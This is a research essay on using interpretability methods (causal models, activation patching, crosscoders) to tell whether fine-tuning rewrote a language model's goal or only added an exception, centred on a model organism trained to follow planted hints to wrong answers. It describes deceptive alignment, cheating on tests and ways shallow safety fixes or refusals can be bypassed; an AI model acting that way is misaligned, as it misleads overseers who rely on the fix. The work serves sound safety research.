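# Telling from a model's internals whether training rewrote a goal or added an exception

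## Two ways training can stop an unwanted behaviour

Developers often find that a finished language model does something they do not want, and they usually respond by training it further. The extra training may change the model's goal, or it may leave the goal alone and add a rule that overrides it in certain situations. Ordinary tests can give the same result either way, so researchers look for the difference inside the model.

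In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions by choosing a wrong option whenever a planted hint in the prompt pointed to it. One question is how psychologists can keep people in an experiment from worrying about being judged. The right answer is D, field experiments and unobtrusive methods, but the prompt opens with a claim that a senior MIT researcher has endorsed E. The cheating model reasons its way to D, mentions the hint and answers E. He and colleagues then trained the model on new questions with the same kinds of hint, each paired with honest reasoning and the true answer. The cheating became rare, but it partly returned when they later trained the model on examples of cheating again.

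The fix may have rewritten the model's goal or added an exception. Suppose the original model, the one just before the fix, ranked the options by how strongly the prompt endorsed them. If the fix rewrote that goal, the model now ranks options by what the reasoning supports, and its behaviour should change wherever it uses the ranking. If the fix added an exception, the hint still moves E to the top of the ranking, but a further rule blocks E when the input meets some condition, which might be as narrow as "a sentence credits an answer to an expert". A third possibility is reweighting, in which the mechanism that favours the hinted option remains but has less influence on every input.

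A "goal" here means whatever inside a model ranks outcomes and steers its behaviour across many situations. A language model may have several goals, or no unified one. The word may also be too strong for the hint case. The original model answered normally when the prompt held no hint, so its cheating may itself have been an exception on top of ordinary question answering. A fix could then have removed that exception or added a second one to counter it, and a test with the same hints would not distinguish the two.

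### What fine-tuning changes

A language model takes in a text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The weights are the numbers set during training, often billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the text. The activations are the intermediate results, which the model computes afresh for each text, layer by layer. The weights don't have to store a goal explicitly. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger points out that a model could use its general knowledge to work out what its trainers want each time it runs.

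Attention heads are components that carry information from one place in the text to another. In the hint case, a head might carry the letter E from the hint to the point where the model writes its answer. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something recognisable, such as an expert's endorsement.

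Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. For each example a program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the wanted text a low probability. It then computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient)

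This is gradient descent. Nothing in the rule refers to goals. It alters whichever weights reduce the loss, starting from where they already stand.

Many fixes leave the original weights frozen and learn a small correction to them, usually through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026), a paper on adjusting the behaviour of game-playing models, describes LoRA as learning low-rank updates to the weights. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, the corrected model uses W + BA, where B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, against nearly 17 million in W. A LoRA fix is not necessarily an exception just because W is unchanged. The correction is used for every input, and W + BA can compute something quite different from W alone.

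The cheating model of He and colleagues is a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a known fault so they can study it. Researchers can find out what a fix did to such a model by comparing its internals before and after, which is called model diffing. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) likens this to version control, the software that shows programmers which lines changed between two versions of a program. Changed weights are harder to read than changed lines of code because a weight means nothing by itself, so some tools first translate the model's internals into interpretable directions. The crosscoder, which Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) adapt to narrow fine-tuning in *Delta-Crosscoder*, learns one dictionary of these directions for both models, so researchers can look for entries that differ between them.

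### Why the difference matters

An exception works only where its condition holds. Suppose the fixed model has learned to discount an expert's endorsement at the top of a prompt. The same endorsement placed after the answer options, or in a file the model opens halfway through a task, may not meet the condition, and the model would then act on its old preference for the hinted answer. A model with a rewritten goal would no longer have that preference.

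*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind in ordinary chat models, which follow hints to some extent without being taught to. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with and without a hint, and here the hints used in training always came before the question. The training usually removed much of the hint-following when the hint came before the answer options, but far less when it came after them. An exception would produce this result, but a rewritten goal that generalised imperfectly could too, so the result suggests an exception without proving one.

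An exception is not always worse than a rewritten goal. Hints are sometimes right, and a useful assistant should accept good ones. Gupta and colleagues found that correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, which is a drawback of a change that does not distinguish between them. But when the behaviour is dangerous, a developer who mistakes an exception for a rewritten goal may relax other safeguards too early.

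### Which result to expect from gradient descent

Hubinger's talk gives a way to reason about such questions without examining the model's internals. It compares a model that shares its trainers' aims with a deceptively aligned one, which behaves well in training because doing so serves some other aim. The two behave alike throughout training, so the training data alone cannot determine which one results. The outcome depends on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to arrive at one solution when several fit the data equally well. In Hubinger's example, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, it sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training examples just as well.

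One can then compare the candidates by how many steps it takes to reach each one from the current model and how much each step improves performance. One can also compare the finished candidates by how much information the weights need to specify each one and how much computation it takes to run.

The main reason to expect an exception is that training starts from a model in which the old goal is already at work, and a small override may be the shortest route to a low loss. The pressure to change then fades. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the wanted token, and the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. The push therefore falls from half its maximum at p = 0.5 to a hundredth at p = 0.99. Once the model reliably answers D, for whatever reason, gradient descent has almost nothing left to correct, and the machinery that favours E can remain.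 Hubinger describes an extreme case, in which a deceptively aligned model performs equally well in training whatever its ultimate goal, so nothing in training changes that goal except general penalties on the weights.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes a related mathematical argument about refusals. Once a reply opens with words of refusal, even a model without safety training tends to go on refusing, because it continues text consistently. The later words already have a high probability, so the gradient comes mainly from the first few tokens. Training therefore changes the model's behaviour at the opening of the reply and barely changes it further on. Anyone who can make the reply begin with agreement avoids the condition under which the model learned to refuse. The proof covers only the gradient at the starting weights, so it shows where training first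 acts, but not where long training might end up.

Fine-tuning can override an earlier signal without erasing it. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) briefly fine-tuned a refusal-trained model on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and this weakened the model's refusals. The researchers then measured how far the model leaned towards refusing or complying at each layer. The refusal signal still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and went higher. The overridden behaviour in this case was one that developers wanted. The measurements also do not show that the override depended on a condition, so reweighting would explain them equally well.

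The argument for rewriting is that one change of goal can be simpler than many exceptions. Suppose a fix must work in k different situations. If each separate exception takes c bits to specify, and one change of goal takes C bits, the change of goal is simpler once kc exceeds C. More varied training raises k, which favours the change of goal. The essay *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* similarly argues that being A is less work than being B and successfully pretending to be A. It adds that while the pretence is imperfect, gradient descent will weaken the parts of the network responsible for B, and that parts that never improve performance in training will atrophy as training reuses their weights.

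These arguments are weaker than they first appear when the fix is short. An exception with a broad condition, such as "any hint of any kind", adds complexity only once however many situations the training covers, and it may be only slightly more complex than a new goal. Atrophy also takes time, and a fix is usually brief compared with the training before it. The essay concedes that the argument from complexity loses its force when a model has already learned the ingredients of deceit from human writing, since further training only has to connect them.

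Some experiments support the idea that gradient descent makes broad changes where narrow ones would be enough. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one domain, and found none that reduced the bad behaviour elsewhere without making the model learn the narrow task less well. This is evidence about how a fault spreads, and a fix may not spread in the same way.

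The balance of the training data may matter as much as its variety. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, analyses a toy problem with two contexts, z = (0.6, 0.4) and z = (0.4, 0.6), and two actions. The model's leaning towards the first action is

(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂) + (b₁ − b₂)

The first bracket varies with the context, while the second is the same in both. The paper proves that a basic form of reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward, leads to a policy that responds to context if the training tasks are sufficiently balanced. If one action is right too often, the second bracket grows and the model favours that action regardless of context. The paper does not discuss fixes, but the same reasoning plausibly applies to them. Training on examples in which the old behaviour is always wrong would encourage a change on all inputs, while training on examples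 in which it is sometimes right would teach the model to change only under certain conditions. Even a change on all inputs might be reweighting, with the old goal still present but outweighed.

Nobody knows how strong these opposing tendencies are in a given training run, so the question needs measurement. Hubinger says researchers understand inductive biases poorly, and cites evidence on both sides. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the path training takes matters a great deal. But networks trained for long enough on arithmetic settled on the same exact algorithm, as they would if the path had little effect. The talk also describes two possible outcomes for an old goal, which may gradually disappear as a better circuit replaces it or may survive unchanged. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey,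 2026), a statement of research plans at the AI company Anthropic, lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as one of the tasks that require interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks.

### What the goal could be

To measure a change of goal, a researcher needs some idea of where to look. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), also from Anthropic, offers one candidate. It proposes that a model first learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from a vast body of text, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the AI product behaves. On this account, the goal would be the Assistant's preferences and values, as the network represents them. Each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character would respond that way, so training a model to resist bad hints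 might make the Assistant more independent-minded in general, which would count as rewriting the goal.

The account also leaves room for exceptions. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, which would leave Alice unchanged and add an exception for that topic. Marks and colleagues also expect deep learning to tend to adapt a network's existing mechanisms rather than build new ones, so switching between existing characters, or adjusting one, would be easier than creating a goal from nothing.

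Researchers disagree about how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains, and Marks and colleagues are unsure. On one view, the network simulates characters and only the characters have goals. On the opposite view, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask, so a fix could rewrite the Assistant's goals and leave the network's own unchanged. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism for choosing characters might pursue something like user engagement even though no character has that goal.

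The evidence so far does not settle which of the rival views is right. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model favours and one it disfavours. It wrote the result that led to the favoured task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the version of the model from before assistant training was typically close to even. The Assistant's preferences evidently affect more than its own lines in the dialogue, but each view can explain that.

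A result from OpenAI fits the persona account less well. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding documents about badly behaved AI to the early training data made the finished assistant behave worse. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training another model on the same documents. That model behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning and did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

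## Definitions that can be tested

To measure what a particular fix did, researchers need definitions that lead to different predictions, and the usual descriptions are too loose. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how one text model chooses between options, lists three things fine-tuning may do, according to earlier work: strengthen an existing circuit, add a thin wrapper over abilities that stay in place, or bypass an ability without deleting it. Strengthening sounds like reweighting, and a wrapper or a bypass sounds like an exception, but researchers can't predict from these descriptions alone what will happen when they change something inside the network.

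### Three causal models

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the remaining rules alone. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested such models on GPT-2 small, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to add three numbers. One hypothesis was that the network adds the first two numbers before the third. If so, some part of the network holds the partial sum. If a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but copies in that part's activations from 4 + 5 + 6, the answer should change from 6 to 12, because a partial sum of 9 has replaced one of 3. This swap is called an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that the theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats as central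 to explaining how networks work. The share of swaps that produce the predicted answer measures how well the causal model fits.

The cheating model of He and colleagues can be described in the same way. Let v_old be how strongly the hint favours the planted answer E over the right answer D, and let v_new be how strongly the model's own reasoning favours E over D. The model answers E when a final score, z, is positive. The original model and the three possible fixed models compute z differently:

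- Original: z = v_old
- Rewritten: z = v_new
- Exception: z = v_old + c·k·(v_new − v_old)
- Reweighted: z = w_old·v_old + w_new·v_new

In the exception, c is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and k is the strength of the override, which the fix has set to 1. In the reweighted model, the two weights are the same for every input, for example 0.2 and 0.8.

On a prompt with v_old = 2 and v_new = −1, the hint favours E and the reasoning favours D. The original model gets z = 2 and answers E. The rewritten model gets z = −1, the exception model gets 2 + (−1 − 2) = −1 when c = 1, and the reweighted model gets 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so all three fixed models answer D.

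The drop in cheating that He and colleagues measured therefore fits each of them. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a hint changed a right answer to the planted wrong one 70.3% of the time before supervised fine-tuning and 5.9% of the time after it. The rate was already 26.1% before anyone taught the model to cheat, so z = v_old is a simplification even for the original model.

The three models differ when c = 0. The fix used 1,000 questions, each with a hint in one of four forms: an expert's claim, a snippet of grading code, a line of metadata or a system note. If training added an exception, c would be 1 on all of these. The training doesn't determine c for a hint in another form or place. If c is 0 there, the exception model returns to z = 2 and answers E, while the rewritten model stays at −1 and the reweighted model at −0.4.

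Rearranging the exception formula shows how close the three models are:

z = (1 − ck)·v_old + ck·v_new

Rewriting gives the same scores as setting ck to 1 on every input, and reweighting gives the same scores as setting it to 0.8 on every input. With an exception, ck is 0 on some inputs and 1 on others. A real fix could fall anywhere between these cases. For example, ck might be near 0.9 for hints like those in training and near 0.3 for others.

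An exception is what Pîslar and colleagues call a combined model, which uses one causal model on some inputs and another on the rest. They found that combined models described their networks better than single ones, but became less accurate as they covered more inputs. Researchers can always assign inputs that fit badly to a model with no internal steps, which is trivially accurate. Similarly, researchers studying a fix can describe almost any uneven pattern as an exception if they pick the condition after seeing the results, so they should state the condition beforehand and then test it on new inputs.

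### Interventions that tell the models apart

The table gives z for the same prompt after several interventions. A positive score means that the model answers E.

| Intervention | Original | Rewritten | Exception | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Switch the condition off (c = 0) | 2 | −1 | 2 | −0.4 |
| Raise v_old from 2 to 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Set v_old to 0 everywhere | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
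| Set v_old to 0 inside the override only | – | – | 1 | – |

Switching off the condition identifies the exception model, because no other fixed model responds to it. Raising v_old while holding v_new steady identifies the reweighted model, whose score rises by 0.2 for each unit of v_old, whatever the input, so a strong enough hint makes it cheat again. Neither intervention changes the rewritten model's score. The exception model's score does not respond to v_old when the condition holds and follows it fully when the condition fails, so the v_old test is worth running both where the condition seems to hold and where it seems to fail.

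One way to switch off c is to run the fixed model on two prompts with equally strong hints, one that meets the condition and one that does not, and copy only the component that seems to carry c from one run to the other. This is cleaner than changing the prompt, for example by moving the hint, which may also change v_old because a hint placed just before the answer could be stronger.

Both runs should come from the fixed model. Activations copied from the original model can bring back the answer E even after a rewrite, because they may already contain the old decision.

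Describing a fine-tuned model as "the original plus a correction" also doesn't show that training added an exception. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) show in *TuCo* that transformers, the standard design for language models, can always be split exactly into these two parts after fine-tuning. At each layer they compute what the earlier model's layer would have added to the current activations and attribute the rest to fine-tuning. The split works equally well for a rewritten goal, since v_new always equals v_old + (v_new − v_old). Scaling the fine-tuning part up or down also changes behaviour smoothly. In Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, increasing it by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. In the worked example, this resembles varying k while c stays at 1. Scaling the part down to zero recovers the earlier model exactly, whatever the fine-tuning did. Evidence for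 an exception has to include a condition, meaning a component that is active on some inputs and inactive on others where the old goal would still matter.

### When removing the old signal changes nothing

Researchers often test whether a component matters by removing it, but this can mislead them in the exception model. While c = 1, v_old enters the score twice, once directly and once with a minus sign inside the override, and the two cancel. Setting v_old to 0 everywhere therefore leaves z at −1, just as in the rewritten model. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the old goal was gone when the override was only offsetting it.

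Philosophers and statisticians have long known the problem from a medical example, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) credits to Hesslow. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which raises the risk. If the two effects are equally large, the pill and thrombosis look unrelated. If Z = αX is the effect of the pill X on pregnancy Z, and Y = βZ − γX is the risk of thrombosis, then Y = (αβ − γ)X, which is zero when γ = αβ. With only these three variables, observation alone cannot reveal the cancellation, because a different causal diagram fits the same data.

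Neural networks are easier to study than patients in this respect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how language models compensate for damage, points out that researchers know every parameter of a network and can intervene as often as they like. It separates a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components, and shows how erasure or self-repair can make the direct effect a poor guide to the total. In the worked example, v_old has a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of −2 through the override, so its total effect is 0. Removing v_old only from the override reveals the cancellation, because z rises to 1 and the model answers E.

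Path patching changes one route while leaving the others intact. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) extends this by moving the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adding up the effect along each path. The contributions sum exactly to the total change in output, so the method can measure how much of the activity cancels. With c held at 1 and a baseline of zero, it would assign +2 and −2 to the two routes from v_old and −1 to the route from v_new.

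The result can also depend on the replacement value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs. The replacement value makes no difference if the cancellation is exact and the replacement reaches both routes. But a real override would probably cancel the old signal only approximately, in which case the value could change the result.

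An exception can work without cancellation. A gate could block v_old and let v_new through, which would give the same scores with no opposing signals to find. A cruder override could subtract a fixed amount, as in z = v_old − 3c. This would also give −1 on the example prompt, but a stronger hint with v_old = 5 would outweigh the subtraction. While c = 1, removing or raising v_old everywhere changes the score only in the fixed-subtraction design. Switching off c on the example prompt gives z = 2 in all three designs, so it is the most informative intervention, although finding c may be the hardest part of the work.

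### Why the old feature may survive a rewrite

The rewritten model's formula leaves out v_old, but the network may still compute it. For example, an assistant has to register an expert's endorsement to report what the expert claimed. Even if nothing uses the feature any more, the fix may create no pressure to remove it.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long unused features last in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar they knew completely. In one version, each symbol could expand in six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. The models soon stopped producing the other three, the deleted expansions, which had made up half of their output. The researchers then replaced a permitted expansion in the context with a deleted one of the same meaning and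 compared the activations. These stayed almost identical long after the output had changed, and the models could still use deleted expansions in the context to predict what came next. The activations began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two changes also depended differently on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Halving it roughly doubled the time needed to suppress the output and quadrupled the time until the internal features decayed. This suggests that noise caused the old features to decay, because a steady push moves the weights in proportion to the number of steps, while random fluctuations add up only in proportion to the square root of that number. When Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely, the features decayed on the same schedule.

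Finding v_old intact is therefore weak evidence about which change took place, because a brief fix would leave it intact in either case. Finding it gone would be stronger evidence of a rewrite, since an exception depends on v_old wherever c = 0. But if c stayed at 1 throughout a long fix, noise might erode v_old even under an exception, which would gradually become close to a rewrite.

Grammar rules are not goals. Luo and colleagues found the same delay in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. When they fine-tuned larger open models on code formatting styles, they found it only in limited cases.

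### What retraining speed can show

Reactivation training, in which researchers briefly train the fixed model on the old behaviour, may not clearly distinguish an exception from a rewrite. Removing an override ought to be quicker than rebuilding a goal, but perhaps only slightly. In the worked example, undoing the exception takes k from 1 to 0, a distance of 1, while undoing the rewrite takes the weights (w_old, w_new) from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a distance of √2, or about 1.41.

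The behaviour also returns before either change is fully undone. In the exception model z = 2 − 3k, so the answer flips once k falls below two thirds, a distance of 0.33. For the rewritten model, the nearest weights that bring the behaviour back are (0.4, 0.8), a distance of 0.45. The reweighted model needs only 0.18, although fully restoring its original weights would take 1.13, which is further than fully removing the exception. Which model seems easiest to undo depends on whether researchers look for the first return of the behaviour or a complete one. The distances also depend on arbitrary units. If a network stored k as a number ten times larger, fully removing the exception would take a distance of 10.

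How quickly a model relearns an old behaviour may depend more on whether the old feature has survived than on whether training rewrote the goal or added an exception. When Luo and colleagues reintroduced the missing language into their bilingual model's training, the model recovered it immediately if the internal features were intact, but much less readily once they had decayed. A rewritten model that still computes v_old could therefore relearn the old behaviour about as fast as a model with an exception.

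The return of a behaviour also doesn't show that the fix has been undone. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models to suppress the direction in their activations associated with refusing requests. On average, refusals of harmful requests fell from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general set of instructions and answers, in which roughly one answer in a thousand was a refusal, and the refusal rate rose to 61%. Yet across all their runs, further training reversed an average of only 0.4% of the weight edit. The models had evidently acquired another way to refuse. In the worked example, this would mean leaving c and k at 1 and adding a new term that depends on v_old. The data and method of retraining also mattered. After reinforcement learning on different data, the refusal rate was only 7%.

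### An exception that always applies

If c equals 1 on every possible input, the exception and the rewrite always give the same score. They differ only in structure, and no behavioural test can distinguish them. Whether the first should still be called an "exception" is partly a question of terminology, but the structural difference could matter later, because further training or a direct edit might disable the override and bring back a goal that no prompt could have revealed.

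No one can check every possible input, so the more practical worry is that c equals 1 on every input anyone has tried. Looking inside the network helps, but it may not give a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many circuits and interpretations that fit the same small network equally well. This is one reason to try any test first on models with a known exception or rewrite.

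### Goals in a maze-solving network

The formulas treat each goal as a single number. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network whose goals fit this description less neatly. Another team had trained it to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

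Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the predictions even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The network had received no fix, yet it seems to pursue different goals in different contexts, so an original model may already contain something like c. To show that a fix added an exception, researchers would have to run the same test on the original model and find that its behavior doesn't already depend on the condition.

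The cheese goal is also spread across the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that track the cheese. They then replaced the activations in those 11 with activations from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels evidently carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

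Setting one of the 32,768 activations at that layer to +5.5 often drew the network towards the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers had not found. "Removing v_old everywhere" is therefore much harder than it sounds. If a researcher disables 11 channels and the behaviour continues, the old goal may still be affecting it through the remaining parts of the network.

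It is also unclear whether these edits change a goal. The network may still prefer cheese as before and go somewhere new because it registers cheese there. In another experiment, the researchers computed the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, then subtracted it from the activations as the network ran. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese and often behaved as if the cheese were not there.

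A fix could likewise make the cheating model stop detecting the hint, so that v_old falls to 0 while the rule z = v_old stays in place. None of the three causal models describes that change. Setting v_old back to 2 in the activations would reveal it, because z would return to 2, whereas in a rewritten model z would stay at −1.

Adding the cheese difference, however, did not make the network seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner had an effect, but subtracting it did not. A simple weighted sum of v_old and v_new cannot reproduce that asymmetry.

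In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents, each to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, and then gave copies of each agent a second round of training on one of eight objects. When the agents later had to choose between two objects at a time, many of them unfamiliar, they still valued features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked.

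Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight, and training raises the weights of the current goal's features only until that goal is attractive enough. Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the weights start at zero, and training stops when the weights of a goal's features total 2. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a weight of 1 each. When training then switches to a red ring, its features already total 1, so training adds only 0.5 to "red" and 0.5 to "ring". The red cross now totals 2.5 and the red ring 2, so the agent would still prefer its first goal.

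This outcome lies between rewriting and reweighting. The old weights still apply in every maze, and training adds new ones. The outcome depends on the training, and nothing in the second round of this example counts against the cross, whereas every example in the hint fix sets the hint against the right answer. The evidence is also limited, because Brown and Young trained each agent only once, and a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the choices almost as well.

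### What each model predicts

The predictions below assume a clean case of each change. Retraining speed is the least useful test for telling the three changes apart, and the old circuit's behaviour is the most useful, provided researchers can find the condition and switch it off.

| Evidence | Rewriting | Exception | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features survive | v_old may survive or fade | v_old survives, and another feature tracks the condition | v_old survives, and the fix adds no feature for a condition |
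| Whether the old circuit still carries the behaviour | Changing v_old has no effect on any input | The old circuit decides where the condition fails; where it holds, switching the condition off restores the old behaviour | v_old has a smaller effect than before, on every input |
| How quickly brief retraining brings the behaviour back | Quickly if v_old survives, more slowly if it has faded | Quickly | Quickly, sometimes after a very small change |
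| What happens on unfamiliar inputs | The new behaviour appears wherever the model uses the goal | The old behaviour returns at full strength wherever the condition fails | The old behaviour returns where v_old is large enough to outweigh v_new |

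## Whether the old features are still there

To find out whether v_old survived a fix, researchers have to identify the same feature in both models. Comparing the models neuron by neuron works poorly, because a network usually spreads one feature over many neurons and uses each neuron for many features. Several methods therefore first break the activations down into features.

### One dictionary for two models

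The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, does this for both models at once. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each set of activations as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers run both models on the same text and record the activations at the same layer. For each token, the crosscoder computes a strength f for every feature in the dictionary, most of them zero, and uses the same strengths for both models. But each feature has two directions, d_orig and d_fix, one per model. Leaving out a constant, the crosscoder approximates the activations h as

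h_orig ≈ Σ f·d_orig and h_fix ≈ Σ f·d_fix

where Σ adds up all the features. Training reduces this loss:

loss = (error for the original model)² + (error for the fixed model)² + λ·Σ f·(‖d_orig‖ + ‖d_fix‖)

Here ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. The last term, the sparsity penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the crosscoder uses only a few at a time. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

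If a feature helps to explain only the fixed model, d_orig has no use and shrinks towards zero. Researchers therefore label features by comparing the two lengths:

r = ½·(1 + (‖d_fix‖ − ‖d_orig‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, count a feature as shared when r is between 0.4 and 0.6, as specific to the later model when r is above 0.9, and as specific to the earlier model when r is below 0.1. If a feature's direction is a fifth as long in the earlier model as in the later one, r is exactly 0.9, so a "specific" feature may still be faintly present in the other model.

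Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were specific to each model. A shared feature's direction in one model almost always matched its direction in the other, but for a few thousand features the two directions were unrelated or opposed. The researchers suspected that Claude 3 Sonnet used these old concepts in a new way. In the hint case, a feature for expert endorsement could similarly survive while later layers treat it differently.

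The label does not show whether a feature affects behaviour. Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added a chosen set of chat features, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. If those features matter, the hybrid's predictions should move towards the chat model's. Using the whole dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start of replies and 59% over full replies. But over full replies, adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than using the dictionary did, so an important change can be missing from the dictionary.

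Another test is to estimate how much a model's output would change if a feature were set to zero. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) does this for successive versions of a model during pretraining.

### Features that only look new

The usual sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look new, and Minder and colleagues identify two ways this happens. In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak direction. Suppose f is 1 and a feature has strength s in one of the models. The crosscoder learns the length d that minimises (s − d)² + λd, which is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model gets a length of 0.8 in the chat model and zero in the base model. Its r is then 1, the same as for a feature the base model lacks.

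In latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores one shared feature as separate entries for the two models. When the activation f is 1, the penalty is 2λ for a shared entry with two directions of length 1, and also 2λ in total for two entries with one such direction each. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared entry.

To detect these errors, the researchers took the 3,176 features that the crosscoder had assigned only to the chat model and calculated how well each one explained the base model's activations. Most of the features failed this check.

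The BatchTopK sparsity rule largely avoids the problem. It drops the penalty on length, keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text (here about 100 per token) and sets the rest to zero. A weak direction can then stay short without vanishing, and storing a feature twice uses up two of the limited places. Most of the features that this version assigned to the chat model alone passed the check. Their labels also predicted their effects near the start of replies, where adding the half with the highest r closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Under the older penalty, the half with the highest r did no better than the rest.

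This kind of error could mislead someone studying a fix. If a feature for doubtful hints was weak in the original model and grew stronger, reweighting is a natural explanation. If the crosscoder wrongly shows the feature as new, the feature looks more like a detector for a condition. Crosscoders can also make the opposite mistake. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reports signs that the standard method overestimates what two models share when their activations differ a lot.

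Minder and colleagues acknowledge that, even with BatchTopK, they cannot tell a feature that training created from an old one that now fires on different inputs. The crosscoder computes a single activation strength per feature for both models, so it cannot record a feature as active in one and inactive in the other, and may list two features instead. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. When a shared feature seldom fired in both models at once, it appeared as a separate feature specific to each model. A fix that changed only which inputs an old feature fires on could therefore look as if it had deleted one feature and added another.

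### Finding small changes

A fix is usually brief and narrow, and ordinary crosscoders handle such changes badly. They fill their limited places with common features that help to reconstruct both models, and a rare feature that only the fix affected seldom gets a place. The Delta-Crosscoder of Kassem and colleagues adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

‖(h_fix − h_orig) − Σ f·(d_fix − d_orig)‖²

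The researchers set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared features and leave these features out of the sum, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. To get text that shows the difference, they have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

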